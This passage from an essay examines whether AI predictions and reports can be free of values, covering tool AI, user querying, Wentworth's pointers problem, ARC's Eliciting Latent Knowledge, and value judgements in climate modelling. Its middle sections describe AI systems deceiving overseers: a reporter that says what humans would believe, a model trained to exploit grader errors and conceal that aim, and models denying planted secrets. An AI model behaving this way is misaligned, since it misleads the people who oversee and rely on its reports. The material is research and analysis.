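Karnofsky answered that the program need not choose its report by how it would affect the reader. In a comment on Yudkowsky's reply, he proposed using one fixed procedure to print the plan and another to answer questions of the form "What will be its effect on ___?", with no utility function driving either. People would examine the output, adjust the program if a plan looked destructive, and carry out good plans by other means. They would automate more of the process only after the program had reliably produced safe plans. He preferred this to working out a theory of safe AI in advance, because people could learn from experiments.

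A fixed procedure avoids the failures above. A weather service that prints temperature and rainfall in the same columns every day isn't choosing its words to influence what anyone does, though someone had to choose which columns to print. Google Maps displays time and distance rather than the number of trees along the route because its designers knew what most drivers want. In Karnofsky's scheme, the designers' values determine the standard contents of the report, and the user's values determine what she asks. That supports the reporting claim, but the predictor itself doesn't need values.

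Several readers thought Yudkowsky had missed the ordinary software that drivers, doctors and shops already use to rank options within a narrow field. Designers can test a route-finder on thousands of trips before releasing it, and if it fails, somebody gets lost. Other readers objected that Karnofsky had explicitly meant a general AI, able to work on nearly any problem. The designers of a narrow tool decide what is relevant when they build it, but nobody can do that in advance for a program that may have to report on both a cancer drug and a tax reform.

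Even a tool built only to predict consequences can end up having to do more when many people use it. One commenter imagined a program that advises schoolchildren on careers. For a single child, it need only predict how each career would turn out. But if every school uses it and it advises too many children to become doctors, a medical career becomes less valuable and the advice is wrong. The program then has to steer some children toward other careers, and a forecast of each child's prospects doesn't determine which children those should be.

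Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed printing procedure would work for an AI whose planning is unlike ours, because choosing what to print requires working out which statements people would understand and which would mislead them. His more basic objection concerned AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that Karnofsky had used as an example. AIXI predicts its own sensory input by combining a vast number of programs, and one of them might represent the world as atoms while another represents it in some way no person has thought of. If a user asks about the effect on patients, the programs may not represent patients in any form a person would recognise. Today's language models are much easier to question than AIXI would be, because they learn from human text and can discuss patients fluently. But their answers may not match whatever their predictions are based on, and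 later work on eliciting knowledge addresses this problem.

### Choosing what to check with the user

Designers can also have the AI describe doubtful effects and ask the user whether they are acceptable, as the impact-limiting AI did with the cancer drug. *user querying* lists the ways this can fail, using three categories that are easy to confuse: potentially bad effects, which the AI flags; effects considered bad, which the user objects to; and effects that are actually bad. Asking works only if the AI flags every effect that is actually bad and the user recognises each one as bad.

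She also needs time to check what the AI flags. An AI that flags broadly may produce far more than the thousand or so items a user could check, so it has to rank them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the triage software will annoy the owner of the coffee kiosk and a 1% chance that it will cause a patient's death. If the AI ranks by probability, the annoyance comes first. To put the death first, the AI has to judge how much worse it is before asking anyone. A rough judgment is enough, since the death will come first as long as the AI treats it as more than 30 times as bad as the annoyance.

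Even a few mistakes by the user can do a lot of damage, just as one bad estimate among 1,000 could when an AI searched for the best action. Suppose the council reviews 10,000 plans for the hospital and misses only ten that would harm patients. Those ten could also be the cheapest, since cutting corners often saves money. If they are, an AI that minimises cost will choose one of them.

Some flags may also be impossible to explain. *user querying* compares this to the Go program AlphaGo explaining to a person why a move might be bad. If the user can't follow the explanation, her approval adds nothing, and the designers might as well have the AI avoid everything it flags.

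An AI could save people's time by predicting their answers instead of asking. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. Christiano proposed replacing most of an AI's consultations with predictions, while still asking a real person now and then. He argued that if the original AI was safe and the predictions were accurate, the modified AI would be safe too. He expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, since even a weak model of people can predict that they won't give an instruction that leads to their own deaths. He also thought constant consultation would soon become impractical, because people would need AI help to answer the questions, and that help would raise more questions.

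Yudkowsky (2015) agreed only "so long as nothing goes wrong". A person who answers one question in a hundred hasn't seen the other 99, and may answer differently from someone who has. He also thought a correct prediction could lead to disaster if the AI searched through proposals until it found one that people would approve by mistake. That danger is real, but an AI that asks people directly can also exploit their mistakes, as the ten cheap plans show, so the danger counts more against relying on approval, real or predicted, than against prediction.

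Yudkowsky preferred the impact-limiting AI, even though it would sometimes ask about things nobody minds. He thought it would probably be much easier to build than an AI that predicts what people would call harm. Christiano doubted that it would be much easier, because he expected that any AI that could carry out instructions well would need to predict its user well anyway.

### The pointers problem

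A user with unlimited time can still judge only what she sees. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI that shows a user pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. If none of the pictures show it, she will rank that world as high as an otherwise similar world without it. If a few show mass graves on the news and she ranks those low, the AI may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news.

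To analyse the problem, Wentworth treats a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal graph, which is a set of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. She chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[U(*X*) | do(*a*)]

where *X* stands for all the variables in her model, and do(*a*) means that she brings *a* about herself instead of merely observing it. Most of the variables are latent, and her utility function depends mainly on these. She wants other people to be happy, for example, and doesn't merely want to see smiles. She can even care about the happiness of strangers she will never think about, because she doesn't have to calculate the whole of U to compare two actions. She only has to calculate the parts that differ.

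For a small example, take a councillor whose graph has three variables in a row:

what the hospital does → whether a patient's pain is relieved → whether the patient ticks "satisfied" on a form

She values pain relief but sees only the form. Before looking at it, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the patient's pain was relieved, and that 90% of relieved patients tick the box, compared with 20% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a tick raises her estimate to 82%, and a blank box lowers it to 11%. The hospital's AI can either improve pain treatment, which would relieve 80% of patients, or have staff coach patients to tick the box, which would relieve no additional patients. She doesn't know that coaching is possible.

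| | Patients actually relieved | Her average estimate after reading the forms |
|---|---|---|
| Better pain treatment | 80% | 65% |
| Coaching | 50% | 82% |

An AI that maximises her estimate will coach the patients. To improve the treatment instead, it has to maximise what she values, which requires finding something in its own model that corresponds to "relief" in hers. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because her variables seem to her to point to real things, and it is hard to specify which things.

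An AI's model of the world may contain nothing that matches what its user values. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Depression is a more ordinary example. People often treat it as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, bad sleep, tiredness and poor concentration. Many psychologists think that these symptoms instead cause and reinforce one another, with no single condition behind them. Suppose an AI has the second model, while its user has the first and wants to reduce a patient's depression. The patient scores 6 out of 10 on all four symptoms. One drug would lower every score to 5. Another would lower the score for bad sleep to 0 and leave the others unchanged.

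If "depression" means the average score, the second drug is better, because it lowers the average to 4.5 and the first only to 5. If it means the number of symptoms at 6 or above, the first drug is better, because it leaves none and the second leaves three. The AI could predict every score exactly and still be unable to determine which drug the user would want. The dispute over vodka and poison requires two people to disagree, but this problem can arise with one user who has a definite wish, if she expressed it in terms of a variable that the better model lacks.

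Wentworth describes an AI in this position as stuck. It can adopt the user's model, which may make its predictions wrong, or use a better model, in which the things she values may be undefined. Having her rank the AI's actions directly doesn't help, because she would have to predict their effects with her own model, and some actions may not fit into it. Genetic engineering, for instance, would not have fit into a premodern person's model of the world.

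Some variables do translate from one model to another. Wentworth thinks that even an alien could recognise the pattern that people call "tree", and his later theorem with Lorell gives conditions under which such a translation must exist. People also rely on models they don't share. Someone may trust an experienced psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed her brother is more than her own, without knowing anything about the psychiatrist's theory. An AI could likewise use any measure that people would accept, by their own standards, as a better way to track what they care about.

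Telling people the consequences seems the most promising answer, but it makes the translation depend partly on what people would accept. A user who learns that depression is four interacting symptoms may have to decide for the first time whether she minds one terrible symptom more than four moderate ones. Better predictions can therefore leave people with questions about values that they didn't face with a cruder model.

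### Eliciting latent knowledge

A user may also have perfectly clear concepts but be unable to find out what the AI knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an AI that operates the complicated defences of a vault holding a diamond. The AI contains a predictor that forecasts what a camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecast footage, and the AI carries out the actions whose footage should get the best rating.

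The footage might look good because the diamond is safe, or because the actions would let someone swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, its internal calculations presumably reflect the theft somewhere, but it outputs only footage.

The obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, another part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Trainers can reward it for correct answers in simple cases where people are sure what happened, and hope that it stays truthful in harder ones. ARC worries that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator*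 answers with what a person who saw the footage and the actions would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief takes it and plays old footage | A diamond | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

The training data can include the first two rows, but not the third if nobody can tell what happened well enough to supply the right answer. The problem is worse when the trainers make mistakes, because a human simulator reproduces them and so fits the labels better than a direct translator does.

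Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case, and searched for ways each method they thought of could fail. One idea was to have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then supply the correct answers. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates a very thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could devise. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that depends on physics no person understands.

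Another idea was to have AI assistants teach people whatever the predictor has learned. The objection is that training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one to explain it. For example, a network might predict how a protein folds long before anyone has enough computation to train one that also explains why it folds that way.

They also considered penalising the human simulator for its structure. It must contain a whole model of human reasoning, so a preference for simple reporters might eliminate it. But a direct translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, while the model of a person stays the same size. With a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be the simpler of the two. A penalty on computing time seemed more promising, since a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

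The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later held a contest for further proposals. One strategy in its *ELK prize results* compares two worlds with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. This rules out a pure simulator, but it doesn't show that a reporter is truthful, because its answers could vary with some other difference between the two worlds. The follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to distinguish cases in which the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay from cases in which it forecasts only that the diamond will appear to stay. ARC hopes that when someone has tampered with the camera, the predictor forecasts the same picture for an unusual internal reason.

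Christiano and colleagues deliberately restricted the problem to questions with plain factual answers. The owner has already decided that she cares about the diamond, everybody knows what a diamond is, and borderline cases don't count. Deciding that the report should cover the diamond is a value judgement, but the remaining difficulty is extracting the answer, and values don't help with that.

### Experiments on language models

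EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that people usually find out what a language model contains by asking it, but nobody has a guaranteed way to recover information that a model has and its users lack. In 2025, researchers tested alternatives on models whose hidden information they already knew.

A team at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the automated graders used in training, including exploiting their errors, and to conceal this aim. Four other teams then tried to discover the aim. The three that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. The models denied it when asked directly, but often revealed the secret when the researchers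 wrote the first words of an answer and let the model continue.

Other researchers built something closer to ARC's reporter. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained simple detectors on the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the detectors caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers in the tests. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in English. The trained models could recover facts that fine-tuning had put into the other model, even when the text that model was reading didn't mention them.

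These results show that a model's internal activity can reveal things that its answers conceal. They are weaker evidence about the vault, because the researchers had planted the secrets or could recognise the deception, so they could check every answer. The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only where people can't check them. A detector trained on examples that people labelled "deceptive" might have learned to recognise deception in general, or only the kinds that people notice.

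### Asking follow-up questions

If the reporter is a human simulator, follow-up questions don't help. If the owner asks whether anyone has tampered with the camera, the reporter will answer no whenever a person who saw the footage would believe that nobody had. If she asks whether it is honest, it will answer yes for the same reason. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates this with an invented conversation. A model trained to give the answer that people are most likely to believe tells the questioner that it is now completely honest. Asked for a superintelligent insight, it replies that the questioner's opponents cause all the world's problems, which the questioner is delighted to hear.

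Suppose the AI has predicted a billion consequences of the triage software, and only one would change the council's vote. If the AI answers honestly, thirty yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, because each can rule out half of the remaining list. But the councillors would have to ask, "Is the consequence that would change our vote in this half?", and the AI can't answer without knowing what would change their vote. They could avoid relying on the AI's knowledge of their values by asking only about topics they think of themselves, such as deaths, waiting times and costs, but then they might never ask about privacy.

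An honest, purely factual predictor could try to say what would change the council's vote, because that is a fact about the councillors. This is a strong argument against the view that a useful report requires a reporter with values of its own. It also means that a user doesn't have to list everything she cares about in advance, if the AI has learned enough about her from other evidence.

But the vote may depend on how the AI describes the consequence. Suppose the software would cause staff to miss 12 more strokes a year among 60,000 patients. The AI could report that staff will miss one more stroke every month, or that 99.98% of patients will be unaffected in this respect. Both statements are true, but the council might reject the software after reading the first and approve it after reading the second. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*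 argues that people's goals are unsettled and open to influence, and that it is very hard to find a principled line between informing people and manipulating them.

The AI could give both descriptions and tell the councillors that their vote is likely to depend on which one they read first. For a single consequence, this would probably be enough to let them reconsider. Doing it for every consequence in a ten-page report would be much harder, and the council would have to decide which ones deserved the space.

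## Value judgements inside climate predictions

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether values affect the probabilities in a forecast, and not only the later choice of what to report. Climate science has become one of their main examples. According to the *value-free ideal*, social, ethical and political values should have as little influence as possible on the internal work of science, such as evaluating evidence. Its defenders accept that values affect which subjects scientists study, what they may do to human volunteers and how people use the results, but they want scientists to draw conclusions from the evidence alone.

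### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot accept a hypothesis without making a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

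Suppose wrongly accepting a hypothesis is *k* times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Accepting it then has the lower expected loss only if its probability is above *k*/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 1,000 for the drug, the scientist should call it safe only if the probability that it is safe is above about 99.9%. If *k* is 1 for the buckles, a probability above 50% is enough.

Philosophers call the risk of such errors *inductive risk*. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to decisions that scientists make long before they accept or reject a hypothesis. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without being dosed, so researchers need a threshold for how large a difference counts as an effect. Suppose a chemical's true effect is twice the typical chance variation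 in the comparison. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of harmless chemicals will miss this effect about 36% of the time, and one that wrongly flags only 1% will miss it about 63% of the time. Only a bigger or better study can reduce both kinds of error.

In Douglas's view, value judgements help determine which errors to risk, but they are never evidence that a chemical is safe. She thinks scientists can't leave all such judgements to politicians, because politicians never see most of these decisions.

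Climate scientists face a similar trade-off when they ask whether human activity contributed to a particular event, such as a flood. *The value of values in climate science* (Pulkkinen, Undorf and colleagues, 2022) describes a sometimes fierce debate between supporters of two methods. On one account, those who favour the "storyline" method worry more about missing a human influence, while those who favour the probabilistic method worry more about finding one that isn't there.

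### Reporting probabilities instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. He suggested that their job is to assign probabilities, which other people can combine with their own values when they have to act. Suppose a test makes it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine. A scientific law can be relevant to many different decisions, so there is no single answer to how bad it would be to be wrong about it.

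This reply also seems to deal with Douglas's examples. Suppose a researcher thinks a chemical is 50% likely to be harmful and can choose between two tests. A sensitive test flags 95% of harmful chemicals and 20% of harmless ones, while a strict test flags 70% and 2%. Her fear of cancer might lead her to choose the sensitive test. If it flags the chemical, the probability of harm rises to 83%, whereas a flag from the strict test would have raised it to 97%. Both figures already allow for the tests' errors, so her fear affects which evidence she collects but not what she concludes from it.

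Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 83%, he argued, accepts the hypothesis that 83% is the right figure, and must again decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. A follower of Jeffrey could answer that a probability is just the scientist's degree of confidence, which she can have without accepting any hypothesis. But scientists usually calculate such figures, often with tools that other people built, and they may doubt the result. Even so, a scientist can report her best estimate along with her doubts, so Rudner's point doesn't by itself show that values have changed the figure.

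### From a climate model to a probability

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells and calculates how heat, water vapour and other quantities flow between them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science*, the cells were around 150 km across in 2020, and simulating a century took weeks or months on a supercomputer. Typical clouds are much smaller than a cell, so modellers use a *parameterisation*, a formula that estimates the clouds' overall effect from conditions in the cell, such as temperature and humidity. Physical theory doesn't fully determine the numbers in these formulas, so modellers tune them to fit past observations.

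Often no single setting fits all the past data best. Suppose a model has one adjustable number for clouds, *c*. It matches past temperatures best when *c* is 0.4 and past rainfall best when *c* is 0.6, and its squared errors are (*c* − 0.4)² for temperature and (*c* − 0.6)² for rainfall. The modellers have to compromise between the two, as the hospital's analyst did between waiting times and stroke delays. The model projects 1 + 2*c* degrees of warming by 2100, and the modellers allow for errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a degree.

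| Weight on temperature and rainfall | Best value of *c* | Projected warming | Probability of more than 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.45 | 1.9°C | 42% |
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 2.0°C | 50% |
| 1 to 3 | 0.55 | 2.1°C | 58% |

Teams with the same records and the same understanding of physics would publish different probabilities if they chose different weights, even if none of them wanted more or less warming.

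The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that values have affected real climate probabilities in this sort of way. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* (2014), breaks his argument into steps, which go roughly as follows:

1. The best available methods calculate probabilities of climate change from the spread of results across today's models.
2. That spread depends on choices that people made while developing the models.
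3. The evidence often didn't settle those choices, and social values did.
4. Scientists can't now correct the probabilities for the effects of those choices.
5. So social values unavoidably influence the probabilities.

The third step partly concerns inductive risk, since modellers may choose the option whose likely errors seem less harmful. It also concerns priorities. Modellers work harder on surface temperature and droughts than on the average height at which air pressure falls to 200 millibars, because droughts matter more to people. Those priorities affect which processes they add to a model, which they simplify and which observations they tune it to match.

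In the cloud example, anyone could undo the choice by running the model again with a different *c*. Real models contain far more choices. Ten choices with two options each would give 1,024 versions, and running them all on one supercomputer would take about 85 years at a month per run. Experts also can't easily estimate the effects of the choices without running the models, because others made many of them, sometimes decades ago, and most scientists know only one or two parts of a model well.

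The choices also interact. Suppose an older part of a model makes it 0.5°C too warm and a newer part makes it 0.5°C too cool. Correcting only the older part would leave the model 0.5°C too cool. Modellers therefore often leave old parts alone, so priorities from decades ago can still affect results.

*Value management and model pluralism in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2021) describes a more visible choice in Switzerland's 2018 climate scenarios. Because snow is important to Switzerland, the scientists removed simulations in which unrealistic amounts of snow built up over the Alps. The remaining simulations should be a better guide to Swiss snow, but because there are fewer of them, they may be a worse sample of the ways the climate could change. The scientists used another statistical technique to better represent the uncertainty. A country that cared only about summer heat might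 have kept the simulations that the Swiss removed.

### Parker's two objections

Parker agrees that the evidence often leaves modellers with a free choice but denies that social values must then decide it. Modellers may add a process because they already have the code, because it fits easily into the existing model, because they are experts on it, or because a leading group has added it. Winsberg could reply that values had already determined which processes were on the shortlist. Parker answers that there can be scientific reasons for a shortlist. For example, clouds affect so many other variables that representing them badly would cause errors throughout the model. Majszak (2025) argues that climate scientists also rely on tacit knowledge and intuition, which are subjective in the same way as value judgements.

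This objection implies that social values influence the predictions less pervasively, but not that the probabilities are more reliable. If a team set *c* to 0.45 only because it already had the code, it would still report 42% where another reasonable choice would have given 58%.

Parker also objects that Winsberg focuses on precise probabilities, which current knowledge can't justify. Scientists don't understand the climate well enough to say that a probability is 0.38 rather than 0.37 or 0.39. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, often uses broad categories instead, such as "likely" for a probability above 66%. A small change in the models will often leave the category unchanged. All three probabilities in the cloud example, for instance, count as "about as likely as not", which covers 33% to 66%.

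The IPCC's experts can also allow for errors that the models share. Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, compare the models' results with the experts' conclusions about whether warming by 2100 would exceed 2°C:

| Emissions scenario | Projections above 2°C | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 (lowest) | 22% | Unlikely (below 33%) |
| RCP4.5 | 79% | More likely than not (above 50%) |
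| RCP6.0 | 100% | Likely (above 66%) |
| RCP8.5 (highest) | 100% | Likely (above 66%) |

Under the two highest scenarios, every projection exceeded 2°C, but the experts concluded only that the probability of exceeding 2°C was above 66%. They would probably have reached the same conclusion if 96% of the projections had exceeded it.

Broad categories reduce the influence of old modelling choices without eliminating it, since a shift from 62% to 70% would still move a prediction into a different category. Choosing a category can also involve a new value judgement, as Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. An expert who thinks the probability of a flood is between 60% and 70% might call it "likely" because she thinks an unprepared town would be worse than an unnecessary sea wall. She can at least notice and explain that judgement, which is seldom possible for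 a tuning decision from decades ago.

Some projects still publish detailed probabilities. The UK's 2009 projections told users they should be able to rely on the range between the 10% and 90% probability levels, but elsewhere acknowledged leaving out some significant sources of uncertainty. Parker suspects that experts sometimes publish probabilities they wouldn't fully accept as their own, partly because there are established methods for producing precise figures but not for coarser ones.

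### Models that stand in for knowledge

Parker and Winsberg later developed the argument about priorities together. Let *H* be a hypothesis, such as rain in Hamburg tomorrow, *e* some new evidence, and *B* everything the scientist already knows. Bayes' rule gives the probability of *H* after seeing the evidence:

P(*H* | *e*, *B*) = P(*H* | *B*) × P(*e* | *H*, *B*) / P(*e* | *B*)

Defenders of Jeffrey's view accept that values affect *B*, since people know more about what they have thought worth studying. But they insist that once *B* is fixed, values should not affect how much *e* changes the probability of *H*.

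An ideal reasoner could follow this rule, but meteorologists can't put everything they know about the atmosphere into a calculation. They use *B*′ instead, in which a simplified model stands in for much of their knowledge. How the model departs from what they know depends partly on what its builders most wanted to predict. The approximation claim therefore applies to published probabilities, since two teams with the same knowledge and evidence can get different ones if their priorities differ. The teams need only differ in which quantities they care most about predicting accurately, even if neither thinks false alarms are worse than missed events, or the reverse.

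Parker and Winsberg argue that even good modellers often can't keep their simplifications harmless, including for the quantities they care about most. A model also takes a team years to build, so people use it for many purposes that weren't priorities when it was built. Users should be more suspicious of its results for those purposes. The high-priority results aren't guaranteed to be better, though, because modellers may fail to achieve the accuracy they wanted, or later changes may undo it.

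Parker and Winsberg don't think this influence leads to wishful thinking. If a German agency gives priority to rainfall in Germany, that doesn't push its forecast for Hamburg towards rain or sunshine. This seems right, but priorities can still cause statistical bias, meaning errors that tend to go in one direction. If the true warming in the cloud example is 2.1°C, every team that gives temperature three times the weight of rainfall will underestimate it by 0.2°C, however many times it runs the model. The error goes in that direction because of how the model represents clouds, and the teams would correct it if they knew. Someone who understood the model well enough could choose priorities to get a convenient answer, but the long-term effects of choices in a real climate model are often too hard to foresee.

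Simplifying a model can also remove information that people need. Parker and Winsberg imagine an ecosystem model that treats several similar species as one. If a community depends on one of those species for food, the model can't show how a proposed policy would affect that species. The community may then be unable to tell which policy to support, even if the model's predictions are all accurate.

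### Better forecasts for some regions

Parker and Winsberg argue that modellers' priorities could leave some people less prepared for floods and droughts. In their example, some African countries might have to rely on global weather forecasts from North America and Western Europe, where modellers don't treat African rainfall as a high priority. Jebeile and Crucifix call the problem "epistemic inequality". Of the 23 models they list from an international comparison of the kind that informs the IPCC, seven came from the United States, three from Japan, and none from Africa or South America. The next round included groups from Brazil and South Africa, but very large regions still had only a few models.

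More detailed regional models cover Africa and South America too, but they take the conditions at their edges from global models and can inherit the global models' errors. Local observations could help correct those errors. However, the coverage of weather records reflects wealth, wars and colonial history, so countries that had little say in building the models may also have less data to correct them with.

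The evidence that priorities cause worse forecasts is mostly indirect. Jebeile and Crucifix think it reasonable to suppose that British models are particularly good at predicting Britain's climate, but a model's origin doesn't establish where it is accurate. Sparse records or a less predictable climate could also make forecasts worse. A better test would compare models from different countries in the same places, to see whether each is unusually accurate for its own country.

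### Several models and openness about priorities

Using several models can reveal the effects of priorities, but only if the priorities differ. If four teams all favoured temperature in the example with clouds, they would all report 42%, and their agreement would not reveal the effect of that shared choice. If two of them favoured rainfall instead, the gap between 42% and 58% would show that the answer depended on the tuning. Modelling groups submitted 89 model versions to the latest comparison as of 2020, but the models often share assumptions and algorithms. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) argue in *Multi model ensembles in climate science* that a collection of best guesses isn't enough to cover the full range of uncertainty. For that, they say, the models would have to represent the possibilities systematically and be independent of one another.

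In their later paper, Jebeile and Crucifix suggest involving people with a wider range of interests. Modelling programmes could set up groups of researchers from neglected regions to identify regions and needs that the models neglect. Adding only a few such researchers might not help much, since they may be reluctant to criticise colleagues on whom their careers depend. Policymakers and panels of citizens could help choose the criteria for evaluating models, which is much cheaper than building a new model in every country. The range of projections might widen as a result, but Jebeile and Crucifix think the estimates of uncertainty could be more reliable.

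Scientists could also be more open about their priorities. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report acknowledges that social values affect how scientists construct and communicate climate information. But Pulkkinen and colleagues note that the part of the report on physical science discusses values in only two chapters, and that its summary for policymakers doesn't mention them. They recommend openness, more diverse research teams and consulting the people who use the results, though they point out that future generations can't be consulted and that today's users may reasonably disagree.

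Modellers who are open about their priorities can warn users that rainfall, for example, was a low one. They usually can't tell users what the probability would have been with different priorities, because they don't know. Openness therefore works better for decisions that scientists are still making than for those already built into a model. Before choosing a method, a climate service, which supplies forecasts for particular decisions, can ask a city which errors would harm it most.

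The problem is therefore more serious in some sciences than in others. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable when the choice of method adds little uncertainty to the probabilities and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate them. Climate science doesn't meet these conditions well. The hospital's analyst might come closer to meeting them with a small model of waiting times, because she could rerun it with different weights and show the council how much the answer changes.

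## Whether finding what is relevant requires values

In climate science, the values that affect a prediction belong to the people who build and use the models. Heylighen's inseparability claim goes further, because it says that an intelligence needs values just to find its way around a complex world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing can examine every possible consequence of its actions, because there are far too many.
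2. So an intelligence needs something that picks out what is relevant.
3. Values do that work.
4. So an intelligence's knowledge and its values are inseparable, and the orthogonality thesis (that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal) fails for language models.

### The frame problem

Heylighen calls the difficulty that values are supposed to solve the *frame problem*. The term comes from a narrower puzzle that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, a program that reasons by logic might have one rule for how painting an object changes its colour and another for how moving it changes its position. If someone paints a red block blue and carries it into the garden, the program can deduce that the block is in the garden. It can't deduce that the block is still blue, because neither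 rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Programmers could add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require almost 100,000 rules. Researchers have more or less solved this version by having programs assume that things stay the same unless there is evidence of a change.

Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor took up the wider question, which remains open, of which beliefs a robot should reconsider when it acts. If it takes a cup from a cupboard, the cup's location changes and the room temperature doesn't, but any spoon in the cup has moved too. A robot that knows as much as a person can't check every belief each time it lifts an arm. Telling it to consider only what is relevant doesn't help much, because relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it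 can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning, it matters that the shelf is clear. The robot also has to recognise which situation it is in, and to do that it must already pick out the situation's relevant features. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus therefore warned of a "regress of contexts".

Heylighen uses the term more loosely to mean the explosion in the number of possible sequences of events. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, so there are 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 10^2000 ways to write a 500-word answer.

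A predictor can't list this many sequences, but it doesn't always need to. Suppose 60 patients arrive at the hospital, each with one of 30 complaints. There are again 30^60 possible sequences, yet the analyst can find the expected total treatment time by multiplying the average time per patient by 60. Chess programs can also skip many sequences. Once a program has found a good move, it can reject another move as soon as it finds one reply that makes that move worse than the first, without checking the remaining replies. At best this reduces the 4 × 10^88 sequences to about 4 × 10^44, which is still far too many to search. So Heylighen is right that chess players need a way to ignore most possibilities, and the same is surely true of most real-world planning, but a huge number of possibilities isn't enough to prove that need.

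### Relevance realization

Heylighen draws on the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, who calls the ability to find relevant information *relevance realization*. Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argued in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* that explaining this ability is a problem throughout the study of the mind. In the lecture *Ep. 27 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis Problem Formulation*, Vervaeke uses the same chess figures and adds that people can't be checking each possibility and rejecting the useless ones, since that would mean searching everything. They use heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "control the centre of the board". People save time with a heuristic by judging in advance where to look, so it can also mislead them. Vervaeke recalls exploiting an opponent's fixation on the centre by attacking from the edges.

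*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues, 2024) argues that heuristics don't solve the problem of finding what is relevant. To choose the right rule of thumb, you must already know what sort of problem you face, which requires knowing which of its features are relevant. To search for those features, you need to know where to search, and so on without end. The paper concludes that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization. Even in machine learning, programmers have always framed the algorithm's world for it, so it never encounters the problem. Organisms do encounter it, and they can solve it because they have their own goals, which come ultimately from the need to stay alive.

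Heylighen cites this work with approval but disagrees with part of it. He agrees that language models have no drive to survive, yet he thinks they still find what is relevant, using what he calls "acquired preferences" from human text. If he is right, a system can find what is relevant by borrowing human values, without having values of its own. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that language models only mimic relevance realization, which their argument allows. That distinction may matter for a theory of life or consciousness, but it matters much less to a council that wants a forecast, provided the forecast includes the missed strokes and leaves out the floor tiles.

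Their case also depends on what is relevant *for* the thinker. According to the philosopher Seager, the many versions of the frame problem all centre on the relation "x is relevant to y", and y needn't be the thinker's own survival. A doctor can tell which symptoms are relevant to a stroke without being at risk of one. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns Vervaeke's theory into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. It too treats relevance as specific to a task, which a user can supply.

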